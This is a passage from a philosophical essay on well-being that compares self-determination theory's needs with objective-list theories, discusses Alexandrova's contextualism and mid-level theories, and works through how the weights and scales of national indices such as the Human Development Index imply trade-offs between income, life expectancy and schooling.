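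Anderson would treat the hermit's twenty contented years as good evidence that solitude suits her. The evidence isn't conclusive, because she may have forgotten what company is like, just as Diane didn't know what politics would be like until she tried it. If the hermit spent a month with friends and realized she had missed them, that would be evidence against solitude suiting her. Whether anyone should arrange the month is a separate question. A neighbour might reasonably invite her to supper, but if she went and didn't enjoy it, he would have little reason to keep asking.

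## Can a list of needs serve as a list of what is good for people?

An objective-list theory of well-being might say that friendship and several other things are good for everybody, including people who neither want nor miss them. Self-determination theory (SDT) seems able to supply such a list, because SDT researchers make much the same claim about their three needs.

### Which things, and why those things?

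A theory of well-being can list the things that are good for people, explain why those things are good for them, or do both. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, calls a theory that does the first enumerative and one that does the second explanatory. He compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the divine-command theory, on which actions are wrong because God forbids them, and someone could accept every commandment but reject the theory. Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks a theorist has to provide both the list and the explanation.

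Fletcher uses this distinction to regroup the usual theories. Hedonists list a single good, pleasure, so he counts them with the objective-list theorists. Hedonists also disregard what a person wants, though people often suppose that only list theorists do. If an ascetic who shuns pleasure for fear of angering his god feels some anyway, a hedonist has to say that it was good for him. Desire theorists, who don't list good things at all, claim that whatever is good for a person is good for her because she wants it.

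The idea of a need could also explain why something is good for people, as in "friendship is good for people because they need it". Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, says that such theories are rare in philosophy and that philosophers usually dismiss them. SDT's idea of a need is poorly suited to this kind of explanation because SDT defines needs partly by what wellness requires. Anyone who says that relatedness is good because people need it still has to explain what wellness is. The three needs are more promising simply as a list of what is good for people.

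### Three lists

Fletcher's own list has six items. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) gives five examples of things that directly benefit people but does not claim that the list is complete.

| Kind of good | SDT's needs | Fletcher | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relationships | Relatedness | Friendship | Loving relationships |
| Doing things well | Competence | Achievement | Achievement |
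| Running one's own life | Autonomy | Not listed | Autonomy |
| Feeling good | Not a need, but part of wellness | Pleasure, happiness | Pleasure |
| Knowledge | Not listed | Not listed | Meaningful knowledge |
| Self-respect | Not listed | Self-respect | Not among his examples |
| Virtue | Not listed | Virtue | Not among his examples |

Some entries in the same row differ more than they seem to. A mountaineer who feels out of her depth all the way to the summit can achieve a great deal while feeling little competence. In SDT, autonomy means willingly endorsing what one does, but philosophers often use the word for something more demanding, such as living by one's own informed reflection.

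Fletcher tests such lists by imagining pairs of people. To find out whether something is missing from a list, he imagines two people who have the same amounts of everything on it, then gives one of them some of the thing that might be missing. If she now seems better off, that is evidence that it belongs on the list. To find out whether an item should come off, he imagines two people who differ only in how much of it they have. If they seem equally well off, it probably shouldn't be there.

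The three needs fail this test. Suppose two women are equally autonomous, competent and close to their families, but one has had a toothache for a year. Nearly everyone would say she is worse off. SDT researchers would agree, since they count good feeling as part of wellness, and Martela and Sheldon want surveys to measure needs alongside satisfaction and mood. So a theory of what is good for people would have to add at least pleasure, or the absence of pain, to SDT's three needs.

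Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list because he thinks including it would count the same good twice. When knowing something seems to benefit a person, he suggests, the benefit comes from achieving what she set out to learn or from exercising an intellectual virtue. This doesn't obviously cover a woman who learns by accident that her adored grandfather was a war hero. Rice could say that the knowledge itself benefits her. Autonomy is missing from Fletcher's list because he had not yet tested it. He had not tested love, freedom or the appreciation of beauty either.

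All three lists include close relationships, which philosophers chose by reflection and psychologists chose with the help of surveys. This agreement is some evidence for both groups' choices. The evidence would be stronger if the two groups had worked independently, but Ryan and Martela (2016) say that SDT's approach to living well draws on Aristotle.

### The case for using the needs

The philosopher Lorraine Besser-Jones builds a theory of well-being on SDT in *Eudaimonic Ethics* (2014), where she argues that satisfying our innate psychological needs "constitutes an important kind of well-being". Her evidence is that people whose needs are satisfied tend to think clearly and feel contented, while those whose needs go unmet tend to think poorly and suffer. She concludes that need satisfaction is a form of mental health, and health is plainly worth having. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, who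 reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that this last step is a value judgment that no study established.

Besser-Jones also thinks an ideal should be one we can reasonably expect people to live up to, and that we need psychological research to find out what people can do. Everyday impressions are unreliable, because we tend to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Her requirement is a good reason to reject some ideals as hopeless, but it doesn't help us choose among the rest, since people can live warmly with others and can also live as the hermit does.

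Martela and Sheldon make a more limited claim when they call need satisfaction the "common core" of well-being. They want psychologists to separate three things: people's motives and activities, the satisfaction of their needs, and how they feel about their lives. Need satisfaction is the core because it links the other two. Volunteering, for instance, might make people happier because it makes them feel capable and close to others. Their claim is about causes and what to measure, and they distinguish their approach from that of objectivists such as Aristotle, for whom living well is a quality of a person's life and conduct rather than a feeling.

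Critics often complain that objective lists are arbitrary. Fletcher replies that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and that a hedonist can't say much about why pleasure is good for people either. Self-determination theory (SDT) researchers can go a little further in justifying their list of needs, because they have published criteria for what counts as a need, though the criteria depend on a prior view of wellness.

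The other complaint is that a list could alienate people from their own good. The philosopher Peter Railton thought it intolerable to suppose that a person's good might "fail in any way to engage him". If a list contained only serving one's proper social role, a woman could be doing well by that list while loathing her role. Fletcher avoids this problem because each of his goods includes a favourable attitude. Friendship requires affection, for example, and achieving something requires aiming at it. SDT's needs also avoid it, since a woman who does only what she loathes is not autonomous in SDT's sense.

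### Nyholm's criticisms

Nyholm admires Besser-Jones's book but finds the theory too narrow. Besser-Jones says a healthy body is obviously good, so Nyholm asks why only the health of the mind counts towards well-being. He also asks why there are only three needs, since Ryff's longer list includes purpose in life and personal growth, and lives do seem to go better with both. Besser-Jones could treat growth as a kind of competence and purpose as a kind of relatedness, but Nyholm thinks this would make the needs too broad to be useful. Relatedness is already broad, since what people want from a lover differs greatly from what they want from a child or a neighbour.

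Nyholm's remaining criticism concerns virtue. For Besser-Jones, virtue is whatever state of character reliably helps a person engage well with others and so satisfy her own needs, and it is good only as a means. Nyholm replies that we also admire good character for its own sake and value it in the people around us. He adds that improving one's own psychological health is the wrong kind of reason for treating a friend with care and respect.

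Besser-Jones could answer some of this by pointing to how little she claims. She writes of "an important kind" of well-being, and she leaves human rights and justice outside the book. A theory of psychological well-being can ignore the body, but then it can't serve as a complete list of what is good for people.

### Feeling close and having friends

Since SDT defines the needs as experiences, its questionnaires ask people how connected they feel. Suppose a widower plays cards every week with three men he regards as close friends, but they find him dull and come only to drink his whisky. He would get the top score for relatedness, just as he would if they loved him. Rice and Fletcher list friendship or loving relationships as good for people, and the widower has neither.

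Nyholm uses Nozick's experience machine to raise the same problem. Besser-Jones writes that what counts is having experiences that satisfy our needs, but Nyholm couldn't tell whether she would accept simulated ones. If she would, her theory becomes one about states of mind, on which friendship is worth having only for the feeling it gives.

She could instead hold that relatedness is mutual care itself, and that a questionnaire is a fallible way of finding out who has it. This seems the better answer, since most people probably know who their friends are. But psychologists would then have to ask the card players as well as the widower, and most of the evidence that relatedness is good for people concerns how connected they feel. People can also feel connected to someone who could not be their friend, such as a television character or, perhaps, a chatbot.

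False friends need not make the widower worse off than a man who knows he has no friends. In *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, Rice argues that unhealthy relationships and false beliefs do not themselves reduce a person's well-being, but they can have bad effects or prevent the person from gaining real goods. On this view, the card games do the widower some good because he enjoys them, but they may stop him from looking for better company.

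### What a good life requires and what it consists of

Nobody lives well without a working liver, but few people would call one good in itself. A liver matters because of what it lets us do and the suffering it prevents. Relatedness might matter in the same way. SDT's comparison of needs with vitamins suggests this, since we value vitamin C for preventing scurvy. Ryan and Martela describe a good way of living as one whose ingredients "then contribute to happiness and thriving", which makes the ingredients sound like causes.

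Surveys can't settle whether friendship is good in itself, because people with close relationships would probably score higher on satisfaction and mood either way. We have to imagine giving the hermit a friend while leaving her health and spirits exactly as they were. If she seems better off, that is evidence that friendship is good for her in itself. Fletcher warns that such judgments can go wrong when something's usefulness distracts us. Friends nearly always cheer us up, so it is hard to imagine one who makes no difference to our mood.

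### Goods that people can do without

SDT researchers admit only needs that everyone has, and they require evidence that people suffer when a need is frustrated. List theorists have no reason to accept either restriction. A person can live very well without ever hearing a string quartet, but quartets may still be among the best things in the life of someone who loves them. Martela and Ryan concluded that doing good for others improves people's lives without being a need. A list theorist would include it if it improves people's lives in itself.

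Fletcher leaves open whether some of his goods are necessary for a good life, or whether enough of any one of them is sufficient. If any one is sufficient, nobody needs any particular good on his list, although all of them are good. A psychologist who listed only the things people can't do without would then leave out all of Fletcher's goods.

Fardell keeps the idea of need but doesn't require everyone to have the same needs. The "personal needs" in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction* arise from a person's own commitments, and Fardell distinguishes them from desires and from aims that a person can freely give up. The painter may need to paint in this sense, though her sister doesn't. This seems truer to the way people talk about their lives, but it gives up a single short list for everyone. Someone would have to find out what the painter is committed to, and no study of the average person could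 show that.

### Comparing the goods

If the painter took the teaching post, she would have more company and less control over her days. She could learn from a list that she would gain one good and lose another, but not whether she should accept the job. Fletcher's list doesn't help with this either, because he says nothing about the relative importance of its items. It also leaves out what makes lives worse.

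The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory of well-being would specify how such goods compare, because the comparison depends so much on context. Crisp replies that people do compare them, for instance when they consider a well-paid job far from friends and family. He is right that they do, but they could make these comparisons without any general rule that a theorist might write down.

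A theorist who weights needs by how much they contribute to life satisfaction no longer has an objective list. Suppose a study found that autonomy contributes one and a half times as much as relatedness to people's satisfaction with life. Counting autonomy as one and a half times as important for that reason would treat satisfaction as the thing that ultimately matters and the needs as ways to get it.

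### When she disagrees about her own life

The hermit may tell her neighbour that she has thought about her life and considers it good, and that nobody else's opinion counts. Her reply reflects what Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, calls subjectivism, the view that each person decides what makes her life go well. Plant illustrates its appeal with an artist who is miserable because of poverty and constant rejection, but firmly believes that his life would go worse if he became an accountant. It would be puzzling to tell him that he is wrong. The painter who keeps turning down the teaching post could give the same reply to anyone who thought her relatedness score showed that she was doing badly.

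Plant nevertheless thinks that subjectivism is false. If my judgment settles how well my life is going, I can make it go as well as possible just by judging that it is. He calls this automaximisation. The philosopher L. W. Sumner requires the judgment to be well informed and free from manipulation, but Plant thinks this doesn't help. A well-informed person might decide that her life is perfect because Paris is the capital of France. A subjectivist can't reject that reason as silly without admitting that some things matter to a life regardless of what the person living it thinks. Under subjectivism, governments could also encourage citizens to rate their lives more highly instead of improving their housing or health.

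This argument assumes that people can choose what to believe about their lives. Plant reports that he has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, but it is easier to announce a judgment than to make it sincerely. The painter could not start to think accountancy fulfilling just by deciding to. A subjectivist can therefore say that a person's well-being depends on what she really cares about, which she can't change at will. But people's standards do change over time, and the subjectivist would have to say that a woman whose hopes had shrunk to fit her circumstances was doing better.

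Plant also objects that judging one's life as a whole takes abilities that dogs and some people with cognitive disabilities lack. Subjectivists would have to say that setting a dog on fire doesn't reduce its well-being. They could reply that well-being is happiness for animals and life satisfaction for human beings. But then, Plant argues, at some point in the course of evolution there must have been a child whose well-being was life satisfaction and whose parents' well-being was happiness, although the child's mind was barely more sophisticated than theirs. This is probably the more damaging objection. A list of needs does better here, at least for small children, because a baby can lack affection long before she can assess her life.

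Plant, however, does not defend an objective list and is sympathetic to hedonism. A hedonist would say that the miserable artist is wrong about his own good, but would not say the same of the hermit, who is usually cheerful. Rejecting subjectivism therefore allows that the hermit is missing something, but does not show that she is. A list theorist may think she is missing friendship, but even then should not expect the neighbour to supply it by sitting with her. If friendship requires affection, as Fletcher thinks, company she doesn't care for would not provide it.

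### What need research can do for a list

Psychologists can still help someone draw up an objective list, for example by suggesting candidates. Some now study novelty as a possible need, and a philosopher who had never considered it could imagine two otherwise similar lives, one far more varied, and ask which is better. The constructs that Martela and Sheldon collected include many more candidates, such as being respected.

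Research can also cast doubt on items already on a list. Fletcher allows that something may seem good in itself only because it is useful, and psychologists can find out what is useful. His list includes self-respect, for example. If SDT researchers are right that self-esteem results from satisfying other needs, self-respect may seem valuable partly because people who have it usually have friends and achievements too. Self-respect could still belong on the list, since it may be more than a good opinion of oneself, and something can be good in itself whatever causes it. But Fletcher would have reason to repeat his test with two people who have equally good friends and equal achievements and differ only in self-respect.

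Finally, research can show what the goods on a list depend on. Besser-Jones draws on studies of how people carry out their intentions. A dieter who plans exactly what she will eat and when is more likely to succeed than one who merely resolves to eat less. Besser-Jones thinks that people who want to become more caring should make equally concrete plans. If this is right, the painter's sister would do better to plan to telephone every Sunday after lunch than to resolve to be a better sister.

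## Does well-being mean the same thing in every setting?

To measure well-being, a hospital may look at its patients' pain, a development agency at income and schooling, a school at its youngest pupils' readiness to learn, and a therapist at a client's recovery from depression. Alexandrova (2017), in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, calls this variety construct pluralism. Some of it comes from disagreement about what well-being is, and some from researchers measuring whatever they are best placed to measure. But she thinks the word also changes its meaning from one setting to another, and she approves of the variety. In an interview, 3:16's *On the Science of Wellbeing*, she says it would be a shame if development economists defined well-being as developmental psychologists do. If she is right, researchers may be wrong to look for a single list of needs.

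### One woman, three assessments

Alexandrova's main example is Masha, a pregnant woman whom three people ask how she is doing. She slips on an icy pavement and hurts her knee, and a passer-by helps her to a bench. Once he knows she is not badly hurt and can get home, he can reasonably think she is all right. At dinner, a close friend asks the same question in private. Masha is worried about her partner's insecure job and unhappy about having given up her PhD, so the friend concludes she is not doing well. A social worker then asks about money and support, and concludes Masha is doing fine because she has savings and a helpful family.

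Masha's life is the same in all three conversations, but the passer-by requires much less than the friend does to count her as doing well. Alexandrova calls this threshold dependence, meaning that how much a person must have to count as doing well varies with the setting. The three people also consider different goods: physical safety, hopes and moods, and money and support. She calls this constitutive dependence, because she thinks what makes up well-being also varies with the setting.

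Alexandrova explains this with contextualism, the view that the meaning of "Masha is doing well" depends partly on the setting in which someone says it. All three people can then be right. She also considers two other explanations. Circumscriptionists say that only the friend is really talking about well-being and the others use the word loosely. According to differential realisation, the word always means the same thing, but different facts make it true that someone is doing well in different circumstances, much as being fit might take strong legs in a cyclist and strong arms in a climber.

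Contextualism is about the meaning of words, so it leaves open whether one theory could explain all the shifts. A hedonist might say that the passer-by asks about bodily pain and the friend about all of Masha's feelings, but that pleasure and pain matter in both cases. Alexandrova doubts that such a master theory is available, or that anyone needs it. She calls contextualism combined with this doubt "variantism". Using a comparison from the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, she says she thinks of hedonism and its rivals as more like a toolbox, from which researchers can take useful ideas, than a vending machine. People expect a theory to work like a vending machine, producing the right measure of refugees' well-being when they put in the facts about refugees.

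### Theories for kinds of people

She wants researchers and philosophers to use these tools to build mid-level theories, each about one kind of person in one kind of setting, such as people with dementia or families caring for someone who is ill. She contrasts these theories with "high" theories like hedonism, which are about people in general.

One of Alexandrova's cases is a toddler with Down's syndrome whom a family has just adopted from an orphanage in a very poor place. A teacher assessing him will ask whether he is still badly undernourished, whether he still spends his days staring at the ceiling, and whether he is learning to trust people and to play, but not whether he is trying to communicate as many toddlers do. In her review of Alexandrova's book, *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, Besser explains that a mid-level theory depends on what kind of person it is about, who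 is asking, and how much the asker can do to help.

On this account, a mid-level theory justifies a construct, and researchers then write questionnaires to measure it. A high theory only inspires the mid-level one. Besser finds it unclear what role this leaves for high theories. Alexandrova answers in the interview that scientists should study existing theories but don't need philosophers' approval for their measures.

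### What makes a childhood go well?

Alexandrova's most developed example is a theory of child well-being. *Toward a Theory of Child Well-Being* (Raghavan and Alexandrova, 2015) argues that researchers have plenty of indicators but no agreed account of what these should measure. A 2012 UNICEF report covered 13 domains, and another team compared European countries on 51 indicators. A measure for child welfare workers had 43 scales, of which only four concerned how the child was functioning. After the United States made child well-being an explicit aim of federal policy in 1997, officials divided it into families' capacity to provide for children, educational services, and health services, so a state could do well on all three without knowing whether its foster children ever played.

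Raghavan and Alexandrova test theories against what they call a non-reduction constraint, which requires that child well-being matter in itself and not only as a stage on the way to adult well-being. A theory that violated this constraint would imply that a girl who died at ten, after a happy and busy childhood, had gained nothing from it.

The usual theories of well-being fit children badly. Many desire theorists count only considered or informed desires, which a two-year-old hardly has. Hedonism applies to small children, but Alexandrova thinks it poorly captures the importance of growth and exploration. A hedonist would have to say that a toddler who sat contentedly in front of a screen all day was doing well during that time. According to Besser, Alexandrova thinks only a modified objective-list theory can inspire the right approach to children's well-being.

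Raghavan and Alexandrova propose that a child does well if she develops the capacities appropriate to her stage that will equip her for successful adulthood, given her environment, and if she engages with the world in ways appropriate to a child. The first condition explains why missing school is bad for a child even if she enjoys her days at home, and the second explains why it is bad for her to spend her childhood being drilled for examinations, even if she passes them.

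Education officials often equate child well-being with readiness for school, which covers only preparation for later life. To learn about the rest of a child's well-being, they would have to find out whether four-year-olds explore, play and trust the adults around them. They also couldn't use one list of skills everywhere, since a child in a herding community and a child in a large city need different capacities. In a passage quoted on the education blog Downes.ca, Raghavan and Alexandrova call well-being "ecosocial", meaning that it is rooted in the child's surroundings. Statistics about services would still be useful as evidence about the causes of well-being, but not as measures of it.

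The conditions are clearly better than a long list of indicators because they give a reason for including or leaving out each indicator. But the conditions can conflict. In a country where one exam at age eleven decides a child's future, parents must balance exam preparation against play, and they can't work out from the conditions alone how much of each to give up.

Besser asks whether rejecting hedonism for children also counts against hedonism in general. Alexandrova says it doesn't, because hedonism might suit other settings. But hedonists claim that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for anyone, so if exploration is good in itself for a four-year-old, they are wrong. Alexandrova can avoid this conclusion only if "well-being" means something different when we talk about children.

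### One subject with many aspects

Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, gives the best case that well-being means the same thing in every setting. He accepts that the threshold for "doing well" depends on context. A friend who visits someone a few days after a serious accident may say "You're doing really well", meaning well for a person who was recently in an accident. "Tall" works the same way, since a tall child may be shorter than a short adult. But height is the same thing in children and adults, and Fletcher thinks well-being is also the same thing across settings.

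He explains the rest by saying that people talk about different aspects of well-being, or about things closely related to it, a view he calls aspectualism. Suppose the government sends an electrician to check the wiring in the homes of expectant parents, and the electrician reports that a flat is safe. If someone points out another danger in the flat, the electrician will explain that he was talking about the wiring, not that "safe" has a special meaning for electricians. Similarly, if someone asked the social worker whether Masha was really doing well, she would probably say that her job was only to check on money and support. She would be unlikely to claim that nothing else matters to a mother's life.

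On this view, hospitals, development agencies, schools and therapists all study the same thing in different ways. Pain is probably part of how well a patient's life is going. Income is a means to a better life, schooling is often a precondition of one, and a low depression score is a reliable sign of one. Outside philosophy, these differences rarely matter, so people reasonably call all four well-being.

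Hawkins (2019), in *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, doubts that the passer-by is talking about well-being. Words like "okay" and "fine" only convey that something meets some standard, and we also use them for meals and essays. She thinks the passer-by is finding out whether he still has a duty to help. When Masha says she is okay, she releases him from that duty.

Fletcher also relies on how people talk. If contextualism were true, the passer-by could say "Masha is doing OK", the friend could reply "Yes, and she is not doing OK", and nobody should find this strange. In fact the friend would say "No", and the passer-by would explain that he meant physically. But the oddity of the first exchange doesn't show, as Fletcher thinks, that the meaning has stayed the same. A basketball coach who heard a teacher call a boy tall would hardly answer "Yes, and he isn't tall", although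 the meaning of "tall" does depend on context. The social worker's likely reply is better evidence, because it suggests that she doesn't think well-being consists of money and support.

Alexandrova admits that her biggest challenge is to say what unites the different concepts of well-being. If economists and psychologists mean different things by the word, it isn't clear why both count as studying well-being. She could answer that both are asking how someone is doing for that person's own sake, and that the setting determines which parts of the answer matter. This seems right, but it is very close to aspectualism, as Fletcher suspects any plausible answer will be.

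*Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism* (Gavran Miloš, 2026) argues that her analogy with knowledge doesn't help her here either. Some philosophers hold that we can truly say we know we have hands in ordinary conversation, but not in an argument with a sceptic, who demands more certainty. They think the standard for knowing something has risen, not that there are two kinds of knowledge, so the analogy supports only threshold dependence.

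Aspectualism therefore seems the better account of what people mean. But mid-level theories don't depend on contextualism. Whether well-being is one thing or several, someone still has to work out which parts and causes of it matter most for a toddler who has just left an orphanage.

### When two constructs disagree about one person

Alexandrova describes a randomised trial in which job training and extra income raised the earning power of poor single mothers in Britain but lowered their subjective well-being. An economist who measures well-being by income will conclude that the scheme helped these women, but a psychologist who measures it by how they feel about their lives will conclude that it harmed them, so whoever decides whether to repeat the scheme can't act on both conclusions.

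In the comments on *Philosophy of Well-Being*, a Daily Nous post about Alexandrova's interview, one philosopher asked what to do when we must choose between promoting well-being as development economists define it and as developmental psychologists define it. One commenter answered, "Depends on the context!" Another, evidently Alexandrova, replied that this would be a new setting and would need "a bespoke concept", more general than either, that brings together many considerations. She gave the work of Haybron and Tiberius as an example. She added that general theories of well-being could help people build such a concept, but that its justification would have to be political and pragmatic, and that it would not be enough for philosophers to think it the best theory.

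This is a reasonable answer for a minister, who must defend the scheme to people with different views of the good life and so needs a standard they can accept. She might count both income and feeling. She would then have to decide how much weight to give each, as does anyone who builds a national index.

The answer works less well for one of the mothers if she wants to know whether taking the training would make her better off. She has nobody to satisfy politically, and a concept that suits the ministry may not suit her. Her question is whether the money is worth the strain, taking her whole life into account. Alexandrova recognises this as a proper use of "well-being", the one that concerned Masha's friend, but treats it as one setting among many. This general question seems more important than that, because the mother has to turn to it when the narrower measures disagree. She may not find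 a precise answer, and philosophers will disagree about how to look for one, but replacing the question with a definition made for the purpose would not help her.

### The attraction of a single number

The opposite danger is that researchers will stop noticing such conflicts because they use only one measure. In *Well-Being and Pluralism* (Mitchell and Alexandrova, 2020), the worry is that life satisfaction is taking over the field. It takes one survey question, people answer easily, and researchers can compare results across many countries. It also fits the standard equation in the economics of happiness:

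W<sub>it</sub> = α + βx<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

Here W<sub>it</sub> is the well-being that person *i* reports at time *t*, and x<sub>it</sub> is a set of facts about her, such as her income and age. The coefficients β measure how strongly each fact is linked to her well-being, α is a constant, and ε<sub>it</sub> covers measurement error and everything the researchers haven't observed. The equation needs a single quantity on the left, and life satisfaction is the most practical candidate. A team of British economists used this approach to compare the costs and benefits of ending the Covid-19 lockdown. Any harm from lockdown that didn't lower people's satisfaction would be hard to see in such a calculation.

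Mitchell and Alexandrova defend pluralism about methods, which means keeping many measures and definitions in use, including what anthropologists learn from long conversations with people. They also defend pluralism about concepts, the view that there are several legitimate concepts of well-being. They reject monism, which they describe as the view that well-being has an essence, that the concept is clear and has definite boundaries, and that any theory of it must be fully general.

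The case for using many methods is stronger than the case for many concepts of well-being, and doesn't depend on it. If well-being is one thing with many aspects, researchers have good reason to use several measures, since no single one is likely to capture them all. *Well-being monism defended* (2022), a reply to Mitchell and Alexandrova, describes monism as holding, at a minimum, that some essence unites all legitimate uses of the word. Someone could believe this and still want economists to talk to anthropologists. A stricter view, which *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities* calls foundationalist, does threaten the variety of methods, because it holds that a measure is valid only if it measures what the one true theory describes. Busy researchers who have no particular theory also threaten it when they find one question easier to ask than thirty.

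### Can the setting excuse a convenient measure?

If every setting has its own standard of well-being, people may be able to defend almost any measure by saying that it suits their setting. Hawkins mentions research on older people that might treat well-being as adequate comfort and physical safety. Suppose a care home adopts this standard, and its residents are clean, warm and safe, but many are desperately lonely. The manager could defend the standard by saying that loneliness is outside what "well-being" means in residential care.

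In Alexandrova's framework, the standard for well-being depends partly on how much the person asking can do to improve matters. A care home with two staff on each shift can't offer much company. If its standard may fall with its budget, residents who were doing badly could count as doing well after staff are cut.

Alexandrova would reply that a responsible mid-level theory starts from the needs and problems of the people it covers, and that those people should help write it. In the interview, she describes working with the British charity Turn2Us and people who had experienced sudden financial hardship to develop a concept of thriving for people in that position. Research on children in care also shows why involving people in this way matters. Hall and colleagues (2025) note that these children consistently score lower on measures of well-being, while research on their outcomes has overlooked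 their experiences. Their review compares how researchers define and measure children's well-being with what children in care told a United Nations committee.

Asking the residents would expose the manager's excuse, because they will say that a clean, safe life without company isn't going well. If they only meant something different by "well-being", he could agree with them and change nothing. Their complaint is a criticism of his standard because he and they are both supposed to be talking about what is good for the residents. Hawkins makes this point about the social worker, whose standard is helpful only to the extent that money and support go together with genuine well-being. Without a concept of how well someone is doing overall, nobody could show that the standard had stopped being helpful.

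### Would universal needs restore unity?

Someone could also criticise the care home by appealing to needs. If SDT researchers are right that their three needs are universal, the residents need relatedness too, and a definition of well-being in old age that omits it is defective. Toddlers, refugees and patients would have the same three needs, but different things would satisfy them, which is a form of differential realisation. A baby might get relatedness from a parent's attention, and a man with dementia from a familiar nurse.

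Universal needs would therefore provide some unity and a useful check on convenient measures, but they would not replace mid-level theories. A six-year-old could feel free, capable and loved all day without learning to read, and on Raghavan and Alexandrova's theory she would be missing something. Universal needs also would not settle every conflict between measures. If the job training made single mothers feel more capable and left them less time for their children, we could describe their dilemma in terms of competence and relatedness, but we would still have to decide which mattered more.

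Gavran Miloš looks for a unified account of well-being in capabilities, the real opportunities people have to do and be things they value. She disagrees with the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who thinks each community or research project should choose its own list of capabilities democratically. Robeyns has a good reason for leaving the list open, since caring for a relative may be good for someone for a few hours and bad for her if it takes all day. But Gavran Miloš thinks an open list gives us no grounds for criticising what a community puts on it. If a village built a school but families kept their daughters at home, and the women there no longer wanted an education, we would need a standard that did not depend on the village's views. Gavran Miloš therefore wants a single, justified list that people can apply with attention to context.

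The two kinds of list would sometimes lead to different conclusions. The hermit could have company but doesn't, so she may have everything on a list of capabilities and still have an unmet need by SDT's standard. The same question would arise in the care home if a resident preferred to stay in her room. A manager who thought in terms of capabilities would make sure that she could have visitors, and one who relied on SDT would still worry if she never had any.

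## How are the dimensions and weights of a national index chosen?

A government tracking the well-being of a whole country has to rely on statistics, and often some of these improve while others get worse. Incomes may rise, for instance, while people see less of their friends. Officials who want one overall figure combine several measures into an index and give each a weight, which is how much it counts towards the total.

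Suppose a statistics office scores two regions from 0 to 1 on income, health and social ties. Region A scores higher on income (0.9 to 0.6), Region B scores higher on social ties (0.65 to 0.4), and both score 0.6 on health.

| How the office combines the scores | Region A | Region B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.633 | (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.617 | A |
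| Average, double weight on social ties | (0.9 + 0.6 + 2 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.575 | (0.6 + 0.6 + 2 × 0.65) / 4 = 0.625 | B |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | ∛(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.600 | ∛(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.65) = 0.616 | B |

In an ordinary average, A's lead of 0.3 on income outweighs B's lead of 0.25 on social ties. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, depends on ratios instead. B's score for social ties is about 1.63 times A's, while A's income score is 1.5 times B's, so B has the higher geometric mean.

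A small change in the weights can reverse the ranking. In an ordinary average that counts income, health and social ties equally, each has 33.3 per cent of the weight. If income and health remain equal to each other, B overtakes A once social ties have more than 37.5 per cent.

The office could reverse the ranking without changing the weights. Suppose an income score of 1 stands for $50,000, so that average income is $45,000 in A and $30,000 in B. If the office raises the top of the scale to $75,000, the income scores fall to 0.6 and 0.4. The equal-weight averages become 0.533 for A and 0.55 for B, though conditions in both regions are unchanged. The geometric mean would still put B ahead by the same proportion, because both regions' income scores shrink by the same factor.

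### What a year of life is worth in the Human Development Index

The best-known index of this kind is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how UNDP scores each of these against a minimum and a maximum that it chooses. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, and income runs from $100 to $75,000, adjusted for price differences between countries. UNDP takes the logarithm of income because it assumes that each extra dollar does less than the last to expand what people can do. The education score averages the years of schooling that children can expect and the years that adults have had.

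The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores:

health = (L − 20) / 65

income = (ln y − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

HDI = ∛(health × education × income)

This formula implies a rate of exchange between years of life and money. If schooling doesn't change, the HDI stays the same as long as (L − 20) × (ln y − ln 100) stays the same. When life expectancy rises by a small amount dL, the health score rises by the proportion dL / (L − 20). When income falls by dy, the income score falls by the proportion dy / [y(ln y − ln 100)]. The two changes cancel out when these proportions are equal, so

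dy / dL = y(ln y − ln 100) / (L − 20).

In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000 per person, another year of life expectancy is therefore worth about $58 of income per person. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000, it is worth about $5,180. (These are the rates for small changes. A full extra year would make up for slightly less, about $55 and $4,840.)

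The formula no longer contains the maximum values, but it still depends on the minimum values. UNDP set the minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country had a lower one in the twentieth century, and the minimum income at $100 because official data miss much of what people in very poor economies produce for themselves. Neither reason concerns how much a year of life matters, yet if UNDP had set the minimum life expectancy at 30 years, the year in the poorer country would be worth $77.

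The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, centred his criticism on these hidden rates. Until 2010, UNDP used an ordinary average, which let a country make up for a poor score in one dimension with a good score in another at a constant rate. It then switched to a geometric mean. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, argues that the new formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not realise it. On the current scales, an ordinary average would value a year of life at about 10 per cent of income everywhere, or $102 in the poorer country and $5,090 in the richer one. The geometric mean nearly halves the first figure and slightly raises the second.

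A health programme that added a year to life expectancy in the poorer country but cost $70 of income per person would lower that country's HDI, which could matter to a government that wants to move up the rankings. Ravallion (2011) notes in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* that people in rich and poor countries watch the rankings closely and that UNDP has documented their influence on policymakers.

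Ravallion also thinks the HDI overvalues schooling, at many times its economic returns. In 2023, Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years, and its adults averaged 3.2 years of schooling. By UNDP's formula, one more year of schooling for the average adult would raise Benin's HDI as much as 3.4 more years of life expectancy. Probably no one would choose that trade-off deliberately. It arises because the formula counts proportional gains, and an extra year of schooling is a large proportional gain when the education score is as low as Benin's.

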